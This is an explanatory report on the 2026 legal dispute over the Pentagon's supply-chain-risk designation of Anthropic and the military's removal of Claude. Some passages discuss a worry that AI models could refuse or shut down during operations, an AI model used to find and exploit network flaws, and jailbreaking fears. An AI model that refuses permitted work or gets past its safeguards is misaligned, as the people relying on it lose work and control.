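Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. It challenged the designation under the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, where Judge Lin took the case. Hegseth made the other designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An excluded supplier has 60 days to challenge such a designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Judge Lin could not hear that challenge, so a win in her court could not lift both designations.

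Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems and from technology bought for inclusion in them, but not from equipment a contractor acquires incidentally while doing the work. The exclusion would probably cover a targeting program built on Claude, but it would not cover a Claude subscription the contractor's office staff use to draft invoices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the section does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work.

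The 2018 statute affects more of a contractor's daily work because its contract clauses cover whatever the company uses to perform the contract. The designation under this statute therefore mattered more to a company that used Claude to write code or analyze data for the Air Force. Agencies across the government can use the statute, but Mayer Brown noted in July that the designation of Anthropic applied only to Defense Department contracts.

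### The March injunction

On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. She found that Anthropic would probably win its free speech, due process and Administrative Procedure Act claims. That act requires agencies to stay within their legal powers and give genuine reasons for their decisions. Her order restored the legal position as it stood on February 27, before the two posts.

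The injunction most clearly affected civilian agencies. On April 3, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products to its purchasing schedule and its own chat service, according to the law firm Wiley. Defense contractors gained less, because although Hegseth's post no longer put their commercial dealings with Anthropic at risk, they had no new right to use Claude in Pentagon work.

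The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask it to suspend the injunction during the appeal. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The April refusal

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute while that case continued. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused.

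The judges relied heavily on a comparison of harms. For Anthropic, they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." A suspension, however, would have put judges in charge of how the department obtained important AI technology during an active military conflict, when the D.C. Circuit would not lightly override the department's judgment. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They therefore put the case on a fast schedule and heard argument on May 19.

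After the two rulings, contractors could not use Claude in their work with the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. That was still the case when AFRL sent its memo on July 9. The D.C. Circuit had asked for more written arguments, the last due on August 3, so its decision was still pending when the Air Force told contractors to stand by.

### Judge Lin's August judgment

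In her final decision on August 27, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. A court can grant summary judgment without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had argued publicly about the proper limits on government use of AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech.

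Her evidence of motive came largely from the government's own documents. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his risk memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin replied that the old restrictions had been in place for two years and no one in the department had treated them as a security risk. She also pointed out that the government's lawyers had said the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, so Anthropic could not have removed that fear by signing the contract.

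Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not damage a company's reputation and take away a legal right without due process. It had officially labeled Anthropic a danger to national security and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. Lin ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first, since it had shown no urgent reason not to. A response might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to models already installed on the department's systems. Instead, Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

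Lin also ruled that the designation violated Section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth told six congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not discuss in any of his letters which measures the department had considered. Department rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He completed it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

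Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissing some or all of the claims against several agencies.

The judgment also did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), her separate order on relief permanently blocks the measures against the company. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because it had complied with her injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

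The judgment made little immediate difference to an Air Force contractor. Lin's injunction had blocked the Section 3252 designation since the spring, and she had no authority over the designation under the 2018 statute. The main benefit was permanent protection for the contractor's commercial business with Anthropic. Lin observed that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have carried out Hegseth's ban by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. Her order forbids such retaliation, but that could be hard to enforce because a company that lost a contract might never learn why.

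### The D.C. Circuit's September decision

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views.

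The majority's concern differs from the one that Judge Lin found baseless and is compatible with her findings about access. Those technical findings dealt mainly with outside access to an installed model, but a model can also refuse a request because of its training. Pre-deployment testing should catch many such refusals, though it may miss one that appears only in an unusual situation. This does not settle whether the concern justifies calling a supplier a security risk rather than buying a different model.

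The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that the continued integration of Claude into its information systems "by the Department or its contractors" posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court thus upheld the exclusion for contractors' work on those systems as well as for the department's own purchases.

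Judge Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. According to one published case summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet it, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not". At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company. Rao had described Claude at the same hearing as "a fundamental black box".

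### How the two decisions fit together

The decisions have compatible results because they concern different designations. Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 statute, and that designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because they reached opposite answers on whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Amodei refused the clause and criticized the department's position in the same public statement on February 26, so the announcements a day later could have been a response to the refusal or to the criticism. Lin had stronger evidence of retaliation because the measures before her included a ban on unrelated commercial business and an order to agencies with no role in national security. A court could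 reasonably find those measures retaliatory and still accept a narrower exclusion from defense work. But the government justified both designations largely with Michael's memo, so the two courts also drew different conclusions from the same document.

If its AFRL contract contained the clause under the 2018 statute, the hypothetical 30-person company could not, after both decisions, use Claude in the document search tool it built for AFRL or use its Claude-based coding assistant on that project. It could still use the assistant for commercial customers, and the designation did not stop it from using Claude on a contract with a civilian agency.

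If a contract did not contain the clause, the contractor's obligations depended on what the contracting officer had validly required. In July, Mayer Brown had advised companies to ask for the legal basis of an unclear or overly broad request before making changes they could not undo. The September decision did not make every such request binding.

### What lawyers advised

The Blank Rome lawyers writing in Law360 after the September decision told contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Eliminating them would go further than the law required, since neither designation prohibited commercial use, but it may still make sense for a company that does most of its work for the Pentagon. Otherwise, the company would have to keep Claude out of defense projects while the same engineers used it on other work, and be confident enough of that separation to certify it.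 A company with mostly commercial customers would lose more by dropping Claude and might prefer to maintain the separation.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* said the decision rests on a broad reading of the 2018 statute, which could also make companies more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. This prediction is consistent with the reluctance to talk that reporters had already encountered among contractors.

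### The position at each date

The table shows the combined effect of the rulings and the Air Force's instructions. The designation under the 2018 statute was in force on every date listed, and none of the instructions changed a contractor's right to use Claude for purely commercial work.

| Date in 2026 | State of the two designations | Position of an Air Force contractor |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Section 3252: temporary injunction. 2018 statute: in force. | Report Anthropic products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. |
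| After the August notice | No change. | No removal required by the Air Force "at this time". The department's September 29 deadline remained. |
| August 28 | Section 3252: judgment for Anthropic. 2018 statute: in force. | No change in defense work. |
| September 26 | Section 3252: judgment for Anthropic. 2018 statute: upheld. | Claude still excluded from covered defense work, with three days left before the department's deadline. |
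| Early December | Same rulings, with a request for rehearing filed. | Claude still excluded from covered defense work. Whether the Air Force has ordered removal again is unknown. |

The August notice did not cancel the designation or delete the clause from any contract. A contractor that discovered Claude in covered work in late August could rely on the notice to delay removing it, but probably still had to report it under the clause. The quoted part of the notice does not make clear whether the Air Force had also waived the clause's restriction on using Claude.

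The Air Force had warned that its guidance might change with the litigation, so the September decision removed one likely reason for waiting. It is unknown whether the Air Force then withdrew the notice, set a new date or left contractors to follow the department's deadline. It is also unknown whether the government has appealed Judge Lin's August judgment, whether the two sides have discussed a settlement, or whether the department has issued a new procurement rule on Anthropic's products.

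### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the majority's decision conflicted with Judge Lin's.

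Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the D.C. Circuit would probably rehear this one. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, presumably drawn from the most contested cases. The rehearing request did not suspend the designation, so the September decision still bound contractors while they waited.

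If the full court ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude in its own systems, as it could with any supplier's product. It would have more difficulty controlling contractors' use. Its lawyers told Judge Lin that ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. She doubted this and pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with barred companies. The department could also write a prohibition into individual contracts, and a contractor's obligations would then depend on the terms of each contract.

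## What happened to the military programs that used Claude?

The August notice let Air Force contractors keep Anthropic's products in their inventories for the time being. It did not cover the Defense Department's own systems, where officials kept replacing Claude all summer. When the Air Force wrote "stand by", Pentagon officials were already saying the replacement was nearly finished. A contractor could therefore still have Claude on its own computers after the military system it supported had moved to a different model.

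### What Claude did on classified networks

On classified networks, Claude mainly summarized large volumes of unsorted material. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. People asked it questions and read the answers instead of giving it a goal and letting it act. She said it sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain parts of the classified environment, and had no connection to weapons or other things that act on the physical world.

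Some personnel used Claude Gov directly, while others used Claude through other companies' software, especially that of Palantir, a data analysis firm that hosted the model on secure military networks. In February, Fortune (2026) described Claude as deeply embedded in defense work through such contractors.

The best-known of these products is the Maven Smart System, which helps analyze intelligence and suggests targets. The military used it for airstrikes in the war with Iran. Claude sorted and analyzed information within Maven. These descriptions do not separate Claude's role in suggesting targets from that of Maven's other software, so they do not establish that Claude chose what to bomb.

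US forces were reportedly using Claude in operations against Iran just after President Trump had told agencies to stop using it, according to CBS News reporting cited in Ticong (2026), *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. This did not break the president's order, because he had given the department six months to phase the model out. But the war made the removal more delicate, since the military had to replace a tool it was using in the fighting.

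Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, recalled a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realized how indispensable the company was and saw the risk of losing access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

### Why installing a new model was the easy part

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. The magazine reported that the swap itself takes minutes. The work afterward is slower because people have built other software and habits around the old model.

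Suppose an intelligence tool asks Claude to read field reports and list every place and date in a fixed format, and a second program plots the list on a map. If the model that replaces Claude writes dates differently, the map program may misread some reports or leave them out. Programmers would have to rewrite the instructions to the model or change the map program, then run old reports through the new version and compare the results with known answers. The military had to go through its real connections to Claude one at a time in the same way.

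The replacement also needs security reviews and approvals before it can run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

Users then have to learn which of the new model's answers to double-check, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. For example, an analyst who has learned that Claude sometimes confuses similar place names will keep checking place names, while the new model may be getting dates wrong. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), expected slightly more of it early in the transition. She expected the heaviest users to have the most adjusting to do, because they had customized their ways of working the most. She made these predictions before most of the replacements had arrived.

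The department's own timetable supports her general point. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). OpenAI had announced its agreement to supply classified systems more than two weeks earlier, so having a willing supplier did not let the department start at once.

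### How much had the Pentagon removed?

Officials gave three figures between mid-August and mid-September, and taken at face value they run backward.

| Statement | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Officials to the New York Times, mid-August | Close to 100% | Military systems that once used the classified version of Claude and now use another model |
| Michael to Breitbart, late August | Over 90% | Anthropic software removed from all department systems |
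| Michael to reporters, September 10 | About 90% | Classified systems moved to other suppliers |
| BBC report, October 5 | Use ended | Claude and Anthropic's other products in the department |

The first figure comes from the Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The second comes from Michael's interview with the news site Breitbart, which the Turkish outlet Harici summarized in *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On August 26, the Russian business radio station BFM.ru put the same progress at 90 percent of Anthropic's products in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*.

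The two August figures are compatible. A system counts as replaced once its users work with another model, even if Claude is still installed on it. The department could have switched nearly all its classified systems while a tenth of the Anthropic software across all its networks remained installed. Michael also told Breitbart that the software was part of complex systems and that the department had to take time to remove it responsibly.

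The September figure is harder to reconcile with the first. Michael said that "about 90% has transitioned" but did not say 90 percent of what. Vincent took him to mean classified systems, almost the same group that the August officials had put at close to 100 percent. The August officials may have rounded up. Or Michael may have been counting workloads, the separate jobs that a system runs, since the headline of Vincent's report used that word. The officials gave no totals, but as a hypothetical example, if 19 of 20 systems had switched and the last one ran 10 of the military's 100 workloads, 95 percent of systems would have switched but only 90 percent of workloads.

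Without totals, it is also hard to tell how much work remained. A department would normally move its simplest systems first, so the last tenth may have taken far more than a tenth of the effort. Michael's figure barely changed in the two weeks between his interview with Breitbart and his talk with reporters. That would fit with the hard cases coming last, but he could equally have been repeating a round number. All three figures came from officials who had an interest in showing that the ban was working.

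The BBC reported on October 5 that the US Defense Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean news site iNews24 summarized that report the next day in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. According to this summary, the department had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but finished about two months late because Claude was in so many systems.

That overstates the delay. The six months in Hegseth's original post ran out around the end of August, only five weeks before October 5. Davies had since moved the deadline to September 29, so the department finished on time or at most six days late, depending on how long before the BBC's report it had stopped.

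### When did Claude leave Maven?

Maven is the most important of these systems because of its role in choosing targets, and accounts conflict about when it stopped using Claude. In mid-August, officials told the Times that the Pentagon had ceased all use of Anthropic's tools in Maven. On September 10, Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had switched away from Claude "months ago". But BBC sources said Claude was still in Maven around the end of September.

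Michael's version is at least consistent with the earlier dates. Stanley's remark in March implies that the department could not begin moving the Iran operations off Claude before the second half of April. The department was still testing possible replacements across its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If Michael's "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven had switched by about July 10, one day after AFRL sent its memo to contractors, so on his account the July order had nothing to do with the change.

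He and the BBC's sources could both be right. Maven's users may have switched to other models while Claude stayed installed as a backup or until it could be deleted. Some of Maven's many users across the military may also have switched later than others.

The Marine Corps announced its own position months before officials said that all of Maven had stopped using Claude. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs Project Dynamis, the Corps' effort to modernize its command systems, said the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven. He cited the department's recent guidance, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*.

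The claim that all use had stopped is the hardest to defend, since a single remaining group of users would make it false. The statements are most consistent if most of Maven's users had moved to other models by the summer and some part of the system kept Claude until close to the department's deadline. The BBC's sources may also have been mistaken, or describing software that nobody was still using.

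### The replacement models

The department set out to replace Claude with several models instead of one. It reached an agreement with OpenAI in February, then agreements with other AI suppliers for its classified networks in May. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times reported. By September, Maven's users had tried xAI's Grok and newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

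The Pentagon had rejected Anthropic partly over surveillance, but within days its replacement supplier, OpenAI, also wanted surveillance protections. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for operational freedom, but after its staff and the public objected, it hastily added safeguards of the kind Anthropic had asked for. How much these restrict the military depends on their exact wording.

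Michael gave a reason for using several models that did not depend on the dispute. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on only one, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. If the department's only supplier fell behind, soldiers would have a worse tool. This is a good argument for adding suppliers, but it doesn't justify removing Claude, which could have been one of them.

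#### Gemini in four days

A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official cited this as evidence that the military still had immediate access to the most advanced AI despite the ban.

The four-day figure is a poor guide to how long it took to replace Claude. The official did not say which network received the model or what "integrated" meant. Google was already supplying Gemini to the department's unclassified platform, so this may have been an update to a product that had long since passed its main security reviews. Making a new version available is also much less work than rebuilding a tool designed around a different company's model.

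#### The unclassified platform

Claude was never on GenAI.mil, but the dispute ended the plan to add it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. When the department launched the platform in December 2025 for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, it offered Gemini and said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

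ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, almost nine months after the launch. By then, both had been cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. The department expects people to use its version of ChatGPT for work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Until the end of August, GenAI.mil offered models from one of the four companies the department had promised. The ban explains only Anthropic's absence. OpenAI and xAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, yet their models still took most of a year to reach the platform. Claude might not have been available there by the time of the July order even without Anthropic's dispute.

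#### Were the new models better or worse?

Public claims that the replacements work better are based on impressions. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no error rates, response times or costs in these remarks.

The comparison also favors the replacement models. A model on a classified network does not improve after installation, and the department was removing Anthropic's models, so Maven's users probably never received later versions of Claude. If so, they were comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Their preference is useful evidence that the new tool was no worse than the old one, but it doesn't show whether a current version of Claude would have been better for them.

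One story points the other way but is no stronger as evidence. An official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the government platform's missing features, not the quality of its models. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents, connect other programs to the models or use them inside an email inbox, and adding Claude to the platform would not have changed that.

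A fair test would have compared the old and new models on the same classified tasks, such as summarizing reports with known contents, by counting errors and measuring the time analysts spent correcting them. The department may have done this during its testing in the spring and summer, since it had to choose between suppliers. The officials' public statements don't include such results, the cost of the transition, or any measure of how much work it delayed.

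### The exception for Mythos

While other parts of the Defense Department were giving up Claude, its National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic announced barely two months after the break with Hegseth. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Mythos is valuable for both jobs because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them.

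The Pentagon had just barred itself from using Mythos, possibly the most powerful new cyberweapon available. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. Officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, even though the Pentagon did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

The NSA used Mythos to test the military's own networks so that it could repair weaknesses before an enemy found them. Senior NSA officials argued that this would be much harder without the model. The agency also looked for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and tested whether Mythos could help break into highly protected foreign systems. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

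Harici also reported that Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said an Anthropic model breached classified NSA systems, but Harici gave no details. An authorized test would fit the Times's account of how the NSA used Mythos, but Harici's brief mention is not enough to show that the breach was one.

The exception is awkward for the government's argument that Anthropic's products endanger national security systems. Justice Department lawyers said the company might tamper with a future model. If so, a model that searches the military's networks for weaknesses seems especially risky to accept. The government could answer that an experiment is easier to control than a tool in daily use. A specialist can check whether a flaw reported by Mythos is real, and the NSA can run the model on a network with no outside connection. A commander reading a summary during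 an operation has less time to check it. That would justify treating the two uses differently, but it also suggests that the department could manage the risk from Anthropic without a ban.

Davies's March memo allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the NSA's case for Mythos seems to closely fit those criteria. The Times did not report whether the permission came through her office. It is also unclear whether the NSA kept using Mythos after the department's September deadline. If it did, the October report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products was true of Claude but not of Mythos.

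### Air Force programs

Maven switched models, the Marine Corps ruled out Claude for its own use of Maven, and GenAI.mil went without Claude, which it had expected to offer. These three documented changes came from the wider Pentagon ban and the dispute behind it. The two Air Force notices did not govern these programs, and the Marine Corps and GenAI.mil changes came well before July.

These accounts do not identify any Air Force or AFRL program that was paused, delayed or changed because of either notice. The Times described the July order as covering software for weapons and control systems, but did not name a weapon or control system that contained Claude.

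Smaller effects could easily have gone unreported. For example, an AFRL research project might have lost a few weeks while its engineers switched coding assistants, and neither the laboratory nor the contractor would have had much reason to announce the delay.

Contract records would be the best place to look for such delays. AFRL set its deadline early partly to leave time for contract changes, which suggests that it expected some. A contract change that gave a contractor more time or money and cited the removal of Anthropic's software would link the July order to a named program. The date of the removal instruction would also matter, because a contractor that started replacing Claude in April was responding to the Pentagon ban, even if it finished after AFRL's memo arrived.

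## Did restrictions and policy reversals slow US military AI?

No one has named a program that the two Air Force notices delayed, but some outlets reported a general slowdown. On August 17, 2026, the Russian technology outlet CNews ran an article titled *Ограничения коммерческого ИИ замедлили военные разработки в США* ("Restrictions on commercial AI have slowed military development in the US"). Its summary makes the weaker claim that limits set by AI developers and contradictory decisions by the US authorities keep the military from using AI to its full potential. The summary's only example is the July order and its reversal a month later.

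CNews closely followed a New York Times article from the day before, which it credited. The Times's "tsunami of AI disruptions" became a "tsunami of destruction" in Russian. Both outlets described a Pentagon struggling to keep up with fast-improving models. CNews added that bans on some companies' products slow development even more, but named no program, date or official to support this, so the claim depends on what the Times found.

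The Times documented contradictory instructions, the NSA's fear of losing Mythos, and contractors' reluctance to talk, but it did not identify a military program that was running late. The headline in The Philadelphia Inquirer said only that feuds and China "may thwart" American ambitions. The idea predates both articles. On March 4, five days after Hegseth's post, Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) argued that removing working software could help China, but this was a prediction made before the department had removed much.

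The Russian headline can mean restrictions that companies impose or restrictions that the government imposes on them. These are different causes, with different evidence.

### Limits set by AI companies

A company's limits slow a military program only if the program needs to use the company's model in a way the company forbids and cannot get another model in time. The harm that Anthropic's prohibitions did to military work is not well documented, though the prohibitions themselves are.

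The strongest statement about harm came from Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic. Stone reported for Reuters on March 3 that Michael had found sweeping restrictions in AI contracts signed under the Biden administration. Michael said the restrictions threatened to paralyze missions in real time, including the planning and execution of combat operations. He warned of a danger but did not report a failed mission or name the supplier. By then Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions. Axios reported the same week that the military had used the company's tools in Iran and in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

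Anthropic's two remaining limits could have delayed only fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Michael did not identify a program of either kind that was waiting for Claude.

Limits on an AI model matter more when there is no alternative, and in February Claude had hardly any. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. This supports the Pentagon's complaint that one company had too much influence, and it implies that removing Claude would take time.

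By the end of April, Google had agreed to allow "all lawful use" of Gemini in classified settings. Its terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If one supplier's terms blocked a program, the military could then switch to another supplier.

OpenAI's contract limited it to providing its models through the cloud, according to its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, quoted in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). An autonomous weapon has to run its model on board because it may lose its connection, so this limit keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons and sensors. Developers who want a model that runs on board have to build one or buy it from a specialist. The Pentagon accepted the limit in an agreement that OpenAI announced hours after Hegseth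 banned Anthropic, which suggests that the Pentagon did not regard every restriction on weapons as an intolerable delay.

### Work lost to the February ban

Government decisions could slow military AI more directly, by making people stop, repeat or postpone work. The best evidence that this happened is a March 19 Reuters report, published in Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

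One official told Reuters that staff were using programs such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some tasks they had previously given to Claude, including searching large datasets. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir had used Claude Code to make many of the prompts and workflows in Maven, and one source said the company would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, called the change "a loss of productivity".

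These accounts are credible because they describe particular tasks and come from several people inside the system, but they are anecdotes from the first three weeks, when the disruption was probably at its worst. Saunders estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, but officials said in August, less than six months after the designation, that nearly all affected military systems had already switched models. Either the department certified the replacements much faster than usual, or a new model on an approved platform did not need the full process.

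The ban itself caused most of this lost work. The department would have lost it even if every official had agreed on the policy and never changed it. Reversals cause a different kind of loss, because people who doubt that an order will last have a reason to delay complying or to prepare for two outcomes.

Reuters also reported that the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay removal, betting on a settlement before the six-month deadline. Contractors were deciding whether to switch suppliers quickly or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Keeping both options open takes extra work. But a team that delays removal also keeps using a tool it likes, so its AI work may go faster in the short run than that of a team that obeys at once.

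The August notice certainly slowed the removal of Claude. Whether it slowed military AI depends on how much work the July order had already disrupted, and no one has published that figure.

### The June access restrictions

The government also restricted Anthropic's newest models for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon's contract dispute. On June 12 the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The controls cut off foreign citizens' access to the models, including that of some engineers who had developed the technology.

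Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) attributed the controls to officials' fear that hostile users would jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and gain access to powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown worked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to resolve the problem. The Times reported that the government gave no public explanation when it lifted the controls.

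The restrictions could have slowed military work in two ways. Foreign engineers who could not use their own company's model could not easily improve it, which might have delayed the next version. American agencies might also have waited for the current version. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had to halt for two weeks before it received permission to release Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. OpenAI also scaled back the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

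This is the closest case to a documented delay in the government's access to a model, and it lasted at most 18 days. The NSA already had versions of Mythos, and neither the Times nor TechCentral.ie reported that the agency lost them in June. A delay of this length could matter to a team repairing a dangerous software flaw, but it would hardly be noticeable in a weapons program that takes years.

President Trump added to the confusion while the controls were in force. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, he said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, as The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* reported in June. About three weeks later, AFRL told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products.

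Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the Trump administration's stance on export controls "incoherent". He told the Times that it had loosened controls on China and then used its first export controls on AI against an American company. The history of chip sales supports him. In April 2025 the administration stopped the chipmaker Nvidia from selling one of its last permitted AI chips in China, and in July Trump allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue.

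McGuire's criticism is about who abroad may buy American chips and models. If he is right, the likely result is a smaller US lead over China. That would be serious for the military, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon built or received anything late.

### Conflicting signals in September

Lutnick and Michael publicly disagreed about Anthropic in early September. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick said in a September 1 interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day he told Bloomberg Television that the company had "gotten religion" and settled its differences with the administration. On September 3, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and for the "Defense Industrial Base", meaning its contractors.

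The two men were mostly talking about different disputes. Lutnick had settled the export controls, which were his department's responsibility, but he had no power over Hegseth's designation. Michael's position had not changed since May, when a Times reporter asked whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favor and he answered, "not at the Department of War."

The timing could still have confused contractors. Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, the Air Force had told contractors to stand by, and a cabinet secretary was now vouching for the company. A manager who expected the ban to end might have postponed replacing Claude with only 26 days left before the department's deadline, but neither Axios nor Bloomberg reported a contractor that did this.

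### The case against a slowdown

Pentagon officials deny that they lost access to advanced AI because of the ban, citing how quickly they installed a new version of Gemini. Michael argues that the real mistake was relying on one model. If he is right and the break with Anthropic left the department with more suppliers, a lasting slowdown is less likely.

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department signed agreements with seven companies on May 1 to put their AI on classified networks. The break with Anthropic probably sped up these agreements, but Axios had reported in mid-February, before the ban, that the Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work.

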